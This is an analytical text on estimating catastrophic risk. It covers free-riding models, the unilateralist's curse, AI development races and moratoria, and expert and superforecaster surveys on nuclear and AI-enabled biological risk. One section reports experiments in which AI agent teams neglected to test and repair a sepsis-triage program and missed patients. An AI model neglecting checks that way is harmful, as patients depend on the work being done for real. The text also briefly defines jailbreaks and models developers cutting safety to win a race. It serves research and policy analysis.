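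A common cause of failure has the opposite effect on a ban. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a crisis that makes everyone break the ban, and that each participant's overall chance of complying is still 95%. Most failures then happen together, and the chance that all twenty comply is 78%. Researchers looking for a solution therefore do better by trying different approaches, while a ban is more likely to hold if its participants tend to fail at the same time.

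Adding participants to a total-effort problem mainly makes the result more predictable. Suppose an agreement to cut emissions works if countries with 70% of emissions join, and every country emits the same amount. If each country has an 80% chance of joining, the agreement works 88% of the time with ten countries and 91% with twenty. If each has a 60% chance, it works 38% of the time with ten countries and 25% with twenty. The share that joins is more likely to be close to the average in a larger group, so adding countries helps only when the average is above the target.

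### Who does the work

These calculations treat each participant's chance of success as fixed, but people often do less when they expect others to do more. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this for people who maintain a computer system. Each participant chooses how much effort to make, and receives

payoff = chance of success × value of success − cost per unit of effort × effort

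The chance of success rises with effort, but each additional unit adds less. If the chance is 1 − e^(−effort), for example, a participant working alone stops when the chance of failure has fallen to the cost of one unit of effort divided by the value of success.

Suppose a unit of effort costs each of two countries 1, and success is worth 10 to country A and 4 to country B. If each worked alone, A would make 2.3 units of effort and accept a 10% chance of failure, while B would make 1.4 units and accept a 25% chance.

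If their efforts add up, A makes all 2.3 units and B makes none. A 10% risk remains, but the next unit would cost B 1 and be worth at most 0.4 to B. If the weakest effort decides the outcome, B makes 1.4 units and A has no reason to do more, so the chance of success is 75%. Varian shows more generally that the participant with the highest ratio of value to cost sets the level of effort in a total-effort problem, and the one with the lowest ratio sets it in a weakest-link problem.

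Coordination would improve both outcomes. The best joint plan gives a 93% chance of success when efforts add up and 86% when the weakest effort determines the result. In the weakest-link case, the joint plan would leave A better off by about 0.5 and B worse off by about 0.1, so A could gain by paying B to do more. The fund that helped poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol had a similar purpose.

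The order in which countries commit also matters. If efforts add up and A can commit first to doing nothing, B has to supply its own 1.4 units of effort. The chance of success falls from 90% to 75%, but A's payoff rises from 6.7 to 7.5 because it no longer makes any effort. Varian advises having the participant with the lower ratio move first.

Varian treats best-shot problems as equivalent to total-effort ones, with the most motivated participant doing all the work. In this example, though, A would also rely on a 75% solution that B had already built, since A again gets 7.5 instead of 6.7. Hirshleifer found that best-shot problems worsen the undersupply of public goods, and Anomaly points out that even a country that would benefit from acting alone would prefer another country to pay.

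The effect of group size depends on whether the participants differ. Suppose success is worth 1 to everyone, and each participant's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low cost, and also someone with a very high one. With the same curve as before, the average chance of success is:

| Participants | Efforts add up | Weakest effort decides |
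|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% |
| 10 | 95% | 55% |

If the participants are identical, their number doesn't affect the voluntary outcome. With a cost of 0.1 each, the chance of success is 90% for one participant or for a hundred. The number can affect how much the group loses by relying on voluntary choice. For ten participants whose efforts add up, the best joint plan would give a 99% chance. If success instead depends on the weakest effort, 90% is already the best they can do, because any improvement requires more effort from all ten.

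That last result assumes everyone expects the others to do their part. In a weakest-link problem, nobody gains by doing more than the least active member, so a group can also get stuck at a much lower level of effort, or at zero. Varian thinks groups will probably settle on the highest level, since everyone prefers it. That seems plausible for a few colleagues, but less so for rival states that cannot see one another's efforts.

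Penalties can correct for free-riding, but the right penalty depends on the problem. In a total-effort problem, Varian would fine whoever can prevent failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's loss. In a weakest-link problem, a better rule sets a standard of care and penalises only those who fall below it.

According to Anomaly, Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions with solving both problems. They punished free riders, and because they applied only once enough countries had joined, no country had to fear acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, put obligations on only 38 rich countries and none on more than 150 others. Anomaly replies that Barrett's explanation is incomplete, because cutting greenhouse gases also costs far more than replacing CFCs.

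### The unilateralist's curse

More participants can make things worse even if none of them is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but has to estimate its value. If the step is harmful, the group avoids it only if no member overestimates its value enough to take it.

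In their model, each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the member acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One member has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% with four members, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

The clearest historical case they give is from Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

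The same arithmetic applies when any member can block a step that would do good. If a treaty has a value of +1 and all four parties must ratify it, there is about a 50% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the unilateralist's curse explained a recent experiment. In 2016 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. Horsepox is harmless to people, and the funder, the company Tonix, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine from it. But the method would also work for smallpox itself. Lentzos (2018) quotes Lewis's argument in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* Lewis imagines 100 scientists who each decide in good faith whether to do the experiment, which happens unless all 100 decide against it.

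Several safeguards failed to prompt a collective decision. Lentzos explains that American review rules did not list horsepox and covered only government-funded research. People worried by the work wrote to journals urging them not to publish it, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. Two leading journals rejected the paper, perhaps for other reasons. A third, PLOS One, had a committee review the security risks, decided that the benefits outweighed them, and published the paper in January 2018. When journals decide separately, an author gets several chances. If each journal had a one in three chance of accepting such a paper, an author willing to try ten would have a 98% chance of publishing.

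It is harder to show that the experiment was a mistake. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, conclude that making such viruses remains technically difficult even with the published method, which limits who could misuse it. Evans's team also had a commercial sponsor, so the disagreement was not purely about the common good. The case became famous because somebody acted, so we can't learn from it how often scientists consider such work and decide against it. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, reports that almost nobody seemed to notice when Tonix later announced that it had made another relative of smallpox.

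A common reply to the general argument is that rational people would correct for the curse. A scientist's decision to act matters only if nobody else acts. In that case, any others who considered the same step must have judged it less favorably, which is evidence that the scientist's estimate is too high. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for a similar reason, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

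Bostrom and colleagues accept this and work out how cautious people should be. If the values of possible projects vary around zero as much as the errors do, the best threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54 with two people and about 1 with four. An earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, also considers letting one member decide for everybody, and points out that even choosing the tallest would remove the group's bias towards action. With four scientists, the rules compare as follows:

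| Rule | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One chosen scientist decides | 16% | 84% |
| The group averages its estimates | 2% | 98% |

The correction prevents most of the harm but also stops a few good projects, so a forecaster should not assume the danger always grows as fast as the simple model implies. But to apply it, people need to know roughly how many others could act, and that those others have considered the question. Their silence means little if they never thought about it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do the calculation. Averaging does better because it uses everyone's information, but only if the scientists can talk to each other and don't share the same mistake.

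### Races between developers

Developers who want to finish first have a further reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

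Teams also differ from the well-meaning scientists in how they feel about losing. An enmity of 0 means that a team does not mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means that a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

risk = 1 − µ / (enmity × number of teams)

or zero if that is negative. With µ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The reason is that cutting safety always gives a team the same extra chance of winning, but it matters less to a team that would probably have lost anyway. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of being the winner whose carelessness causes the disaster.

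Reducing hostility can help as much as reducing the number of teams. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five. Knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the original settings, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's.

More teams can also make a race safer. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. For µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. But Armstrong and colleagues consider this a special case and generally favour merging teams.

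States could instead agree not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two rival powers' interests. Each can pause or race. Racing brings extra speed but also a 15% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which harms both sides. The main variable is how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

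Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the loser gets nothing and there is little technological uncertainty. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each prefers to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. If winning brought 30% less advantage over losing, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the other races to catch up.

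Someone who thinks losing control of AI would mean human extinction would probably put the harm far above 8.9. A government that keeps racing may think the chance of catastrophe is much lower than 15%, or may care mostly about its position over the next few years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states' beliefs could differ and that domestic politics can favour short-term decisions.

Even if both states agree to stop, one may cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, analyse an agreement that states would verify through devices attached to AI chips. They assume that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, that losing is worth nothing, and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold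 falls to 56%. Quick detection helps deter cheating by reducing the cheat's head start.

Both analyses cover only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect, based on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that additional states would leave less room for a moratorium. A moratorium is also a weakest-link problem, because any one developer capable of building the technology can defeat it by carrying on.

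### When nobody takes responsibility

A group can fail even when its members share a goal and are not competing. In one such failure, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people do less about a problem because others could deal with it. The classic research was on bystanders in emergencies, and sociologists have since studied how organisations such as NASA overlook dangers. Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from AI agents, because researchers can give them the same task many times, alone and in teams.

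In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, but it was impossible to do both. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With the strongest model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

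Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours account for about 84% of the average gap across all five models, which shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers allowed for them. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse on average, but the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

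Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did giving them a group chat. The most dependable remedy combined written safety requirements with a designated safety lead, who could change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, appointing the lead seems to have worked mostly by restoring testing and repair, while the written requirements made the agents more cautious.

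Members of larger teams can be less likely to act. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, had AI agents share a computing budget on behalf of different users. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with one model and from 82% to 25% with another. The average number of active agents therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6 with the first model and rose only from 3.3 to 4 with the second. The larger teams also had different tasks, so size may not explain the whole decline. Adding a lead improved the results at every size.

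The subjects in both experiments were AI agents, so the percentages should not go into an estimate about governments. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same one. Governments have their own interests and voters, and officials can lose their jobs for ignoring a danger. The experiments still give a reason to doubt that each participant's chance of success stays the same as a group grows. If ten independent groups each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Adding ten more groups raises it only if each group's chance stays above about 5.1%. If each group's chance falls to 4%, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 56%.

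### Counting solvers and causers

An analyst should count the participants who could solve the problem separately from those who could cause the catastrophe. Some will be in both groups. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus may find a vaccine or let the virus escape.

Suppose the ten research groups from the earlier example have a 45% chance of finding a complete defence in time. If they fail, each of five organisations with access to the technology has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Multiplying this by the 55% chance that the groups fail gives an overall risk of 5.3%.

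| Research groups | Organisations that could cause the catastrophe | Chance that each does so without a defence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 1% | 4.8% |

Doubling the number of research groups helps slightly if they can work without access to the dangerous technology. If the expansion also doubles the number of organisations that could cause the catastrophe, the risk nearly doubles. Rules that halved each organisation's chance of causing it would bring the total risk back below 5%.

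The analyst should next ask who coordinates the people on each list. Extra research groups will add little unless somebody steers them towards different approaches. For the organisations with access, the analyst should find out who can stop one of them from acting alone, who would notice a breach, and whether whoever noticed it would have the authority to act. If nobody can name who is responsible for the safety of the whole effort, the number of organisations that have joined should not raise the estimate much.

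## Asking experts and forecasters

Historical records and models can't answer some questions, such as how much of the risk a treaty would remove if every member obeyed it, so answering them requires judgement. One specialist's estimate doesn't show how many equally informed people would reject it. Researchers therefore ask many people the same precisely worded questions and collect their reasons along with their answers.

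### How the surveys work

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Recruit both specialists in the subject and superforecasters.
2. Ask everyone for the overall risk by a fixed date.
3. Ask what the risk would be if each proposed measure were in force.
4. Ask how likely the parties are to adopt each measure.
5. Collect written reasons, and report each group's median answer with its spread.

In 2024 Williams and colleagues followed these steps for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on nuclear risk. They interviewed experienced nuclear specialists to find questions on which experts were likely to disagree. Then they emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. To get a range of opinion, they asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them and two who would not. Of the 239 people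 who registered, 171 met the requirement of at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The first survey, on the danger, was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and all but three of them completed the second, on what to do about it.

The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, and the group wrote more than 747,000 words of explanation. Researchers can use these explanations to check whether people who gave the same number had the same thing in mind, and to catch mistakes. Someone who would raise their forecast if they learned that a war had broken out has to lower it, at least slightly, if they learn that one had not. Fifty of the 151 participants broke this rule or contradicted their own written reasons at least once. Williams and colleagues dropped those answers, which made up fewer than 5% of the total.

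### Ten million deaths by 2045

The main question asked for the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts' estimates differed from one another by more than the two groups' medians did. At least a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, no higher than the median superforecaster, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Alexander Sorg presented an article version of the study at Harvard Kennedy School in October 2025, and the school's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) reports the same medians of 5% and 1% for that version.

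The second survey covered six general measures. One was the crisis communications network for leaders, and another was a "failsafe review", in which each nuclear-armed state would search its systems for ways that a false alarm, a technical fault or human error could lead to a launch. A third would have the five recognised nuclear powers agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend high-risk uses. Under the other three, the United States would end the president's sole authority to order a launch, all nuclear-armed states would ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, and seven of them would sign a treaty to stop making material for bombs.

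In each cell below, the median expert's answer comes first and the median superforecaster's second.

| Measure | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 25% / 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% | 30% / 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% | 30% / 12% |
| End of sole authority | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% | 20% / 5% |
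| Test ban | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% | 10% / 7% |
| End to making bomb material | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 6.5% / 9% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | – | – |

The last column supposes a $500 million campaign for the measure.

If each measure removed its stated share of whatever risk the others left, the experts' estimates for the six separate measures would combine to a 65% reduction. They estimated 50% for the bundle, which suggests that the measures overlap. This makes sense when several of them guard against the same misunderstandings. The superforecasters' six estimates would combine to only 36%, less than the 42% they gave for the bundle. They may have expected the measures to reinforce one another, but these figures are also medians, which need not combine in this way, for reasons that the crisis network illustrates.

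People who expected a lot from the network often cited the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters replied that some states already ignore their hotlines, that a government could use the network to mislead its rivals, and that better communication would not address the causes of conflict. Some participants objected to the failsafe reviews because they thought that accidents contribute little to the risk of a war this large and that nuclear states already review their own systems. Many of the doubts about adoption came from the requirement that every nuclear-armed state take part, including North Korea and Israel.

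### What the crisis network is worth

Multiplying the overall risk, the relative risk reduction and the adoption probability gives a rough value for the network:

| Group | Without funding | With $500 million | Gain from the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% × 25% × 15% = 0.19 points | 5% × 25% × 25% = 0.31 points | 0.125 points |
| Superforecasters | 1% × 15% × 10% = 0.015 points | 1% × 15% × 18% = 0.027 points | 0.012 points |

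The groups' estimates differ by a factor of five on the danger and by a factor of more than twelve on the value of the network without funding. The superforecasters gave lower answers to all three questions, so the differences multiplied.

These products need two small corrections, the first upward and the second downward. The experts' 5% risk already takes into account the 15% chance that states adopt the network. If the risk with the network is 3.75%, the risk without it must be about 5.2%, so the present chance of adoption lowers the risk by 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.19. Participants also judged the network's effect as if work on it began immediately, but allowed three extra years when judging the chance of adoption. A network that arrives later has fewer years to prevent a war before 2045, so it would reduce the risk by less.

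The larger problem is that the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose a survey has only three respondents:

| Respondent | Overall risk | Relative cut | Absolute cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 0.5 points |

Multiplying the median risk by the median relative cut gives 1.25 points, but two of the three respondents expect a cut of only 0.5 points. The real survey had a similar gap. The experts' medians multiply to 1.25 points, while the median of their individual absolute cuts was 0.85 points. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.15 and 0.1 points.

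Estimates of the funding's effect have the same problem. The experts' median adoption probability rose from 15% to 25%, a factor of about 1.67, but the median expert thought the money would multiply the chance by only 1.4. A factor of 1.4 would raise the probability from 15% to 21% and cut the gain from 0.125 points to 0.075. An analyst with the individual answers should multiply each person's own figures together before summarising the results.

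Analysts must also choose how to summarise the answers. In the three-person example, the mean absolute cut is 2 points, four times the median, and most of it comes from C. A funder who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it counts the possibility that C is right. But a single careless answer can dominate a mean. Some analysts compromise by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 4.9% for the three overall risks, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 8.7%. Williams and colleagues preferred the median because it is simple and extreme answers have little effect on it. In earlier work, they had also found that the median never gave the highest or lowest result of the methods they tried.

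They advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and much of the benefit of prevention probably comes from avoiding wars that large. Few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, most worked in universities or think tanks, and the survey was only in English, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian officials would see a new hotline.

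Small groups answered questions about particular rivalries. In one, ten experts on the United States and China considered regular high-level talks between the two countries on nuclear weapons. Their median estimates were that the talks would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of being adopted. Combined with the full group's 5% estimate of the risk, these figures imply an expected reduction of about 0.56 percentage points, three times that of the crisis network. Ten people are too few to support a firm ranking, but the comparison shows the advantage of an achievable measure over one that needs every nuclear state to agree.

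### Epidemics and AI

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* applied the same approach to human-caused epidemics, a danger that AI might increase. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that estimate would change in 13 scenarios about what AI systems could do.

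The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% with two safeguards combined. In the first, AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", which trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In the second, governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

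The safeguards would therefore remove 68% of the total risk, or 89% of the increase caused by AI. If the chance of adoption were 30%, the risk would be 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.25%, or about 1%.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a model and reached a similar range. It estimates that AI assistance raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expert and superforecaster reviewers gave similar medians. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but people who work on this subject read the same papers and may share the same mistakes.

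The experts were much less successful at predicting when the capabilities would arrive. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers had teams of virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the experts' conditional forecast now had a reason to use 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

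### A trial with a known answer

Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate soon, but forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment on one of the questions behind it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks related to building a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by putting DNA into cells. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

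In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, what share of each study group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
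| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to both results, virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest away, and the median biosecurity expert fell in between. But the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what novices could do without AI, and they were arguably nearer the truth about how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

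Neither comparison is very reliable. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The trial was also small, with about 76 people in each group. Roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, which is too few to rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success.

Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the respondents again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

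This modest revision after a large surprise seems about right, because a novice's skill at a bench is only one of the things an attacker would need, and a trial of models from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of 2028. The respondents thought a different result would matter. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. But they expected a repeat in 2026 to find that only 7% of novices succeeded with AI, rising to 11% by 2030.

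The second round of answers covered a narrower range than the first. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may come from conformity rather than the evidence from the trial.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt the earlier conditional forecast. AI had already matched the virologists on the written test when Parry and colleagues began their work, yet their respondents started from 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts had given without assuming any such capability. The later respondents were different people answering about a slightly broader event, and they may have thought that a written test reveals little about laboratory work. People may also react more strongly to a capability when they imagine it for a survey than when it arrives. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate how far people will change their minds, and perhaps how much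 a measure would help.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI looked less useful in the laboratory trial than people expected, but forecasts of AI progress in general have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
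|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
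| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most people but gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders said would take six months tended to take six to 18 months.

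These misses are less independent than they look in a table. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to fade would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. Most of the forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

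A different group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, respondents expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

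Even there, the sizeable errors were all underestimates, but the laboratory trial is a reason not to raise every expert estimate of AI risk. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work. A catastrophe depends on both what AI can do and what people manage to do with it, so an analyst should correct the two kinds of forecast separately. An estimate that depends on when a capability will arrive probably needs an earlier date, but there is no such clear record of bias in estimates of how much harm the capability would then do.

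### From short questions to rare events

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead. The longer-range forecasts that researchers have scored tend to be about subjects with plenty of data, such as economic output or defence spending.

The usual scoring rule is also poor at detecting errors on rare events. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster answers many questions about events that each have a 5% chance, and says 1% every time. The average penalty would be 0.0491, compared with 0.0475 for someone who said 5%. Underestimating the chance fivefold makes the score only about 3% worse. A forecaster could therefore build an excellent record while badly underestimating rare events, and would have little feedback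 to learn from.

Forecasters who expect little change also do well on short-term questions, because most things stay the same from one month to the next. They can do badly over 20 years, as they did over much shorter periods with AI. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 pilot study, points out that forecasters lack the data to calibrate their judgement about nuclear use.

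In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for five, ten and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades on at least one relevant question. It may not help as much in predicting nuclear war, because there are no past cases to learn from as there are for the spread of nuclear weapons.

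The largest direct comparison of superforecasters and experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants tended to underestimate AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Together with the laboratory trial, where superforecasters did better, these results give no general reason to prefer one group. The tournament results also don't show that either group is good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, since the 38 questions were about nearer and more ordinary events.

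### Predicting one another's answers

Researchers who can't wait until 2045 can score people against other participants' answers, which are available immediately. In "reciprocal scoring", each person predicts the median answer of a group. The idea is that if everyone is trying to find the truth, and nobody knows in which direction the others will err, each person's best prediction of the median is their own best estimate. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve for decades.

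The method fails when participants think they know how the others are biased. A superforecaster who believes that nuclear experts exaggerate the danger will score best by predicting their exaggerated estimates. The score then measures how well the superforecaster knows the experts and reveals little about the risk of war.

Williams and colleagues asked every participant to predict the median expert's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe and the median expert's answers to five questions about events before 2030. Superforecasters predicted the experts' catastrophe forecast better than the experts themselves did. So their own median of 1% probably reflects disagreement with the experts rather than ignorance of what experts think.

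The experts' scores give only limited support to the lower estimates. Experts in the worst-scoring third had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% in the best third and 0.5% in the middle third. But people often assume that others agree with them, so an expert who puts the risk at 40% is likely to guess a high median for the others' forecasts and score badly, even if 40% is a reasonable estimate. On the questions about events before 2030, however, the better-scoring experts generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note some evidence linking this kind of score to real accuracy, but it is limited and may not apply to questions about the more distant future.

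### Why the gap remains

More discussion does not seem to be enough to get specialists and superforecasters to agree. In the 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), both groups had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much, and the specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

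The two groups may start from different considerations. In the 2024 survey, people with low forecasts stressed the decades without nuclear use, the fear of retaliation, and how large an exchange would have to be to kill 10 million people. People with high forecasts stressed current conflicts, new weapons and the decline of arms control. Both sets of reasons are reasonable, but the lists don't show how to weigh one against the other.

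Selection may add to the difference between experts and superforecasters. Someone who thinks a nuclear war is likely has more reason to spend a career trying to prevent one. Experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts than those with government ties, although there were too few of them to rule out chance. Superforecasters are chosen through forecasting contests, which may favour people who expect little to change.

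According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected more nuclear-armed states and larger stockpiles than the experts did, but a lower risk that anyone would use the weapons. Few experts answered these questions. If the pattern is real, the two groups disagree mainly about how well deterrence works, the part of the problem with the least evidence.

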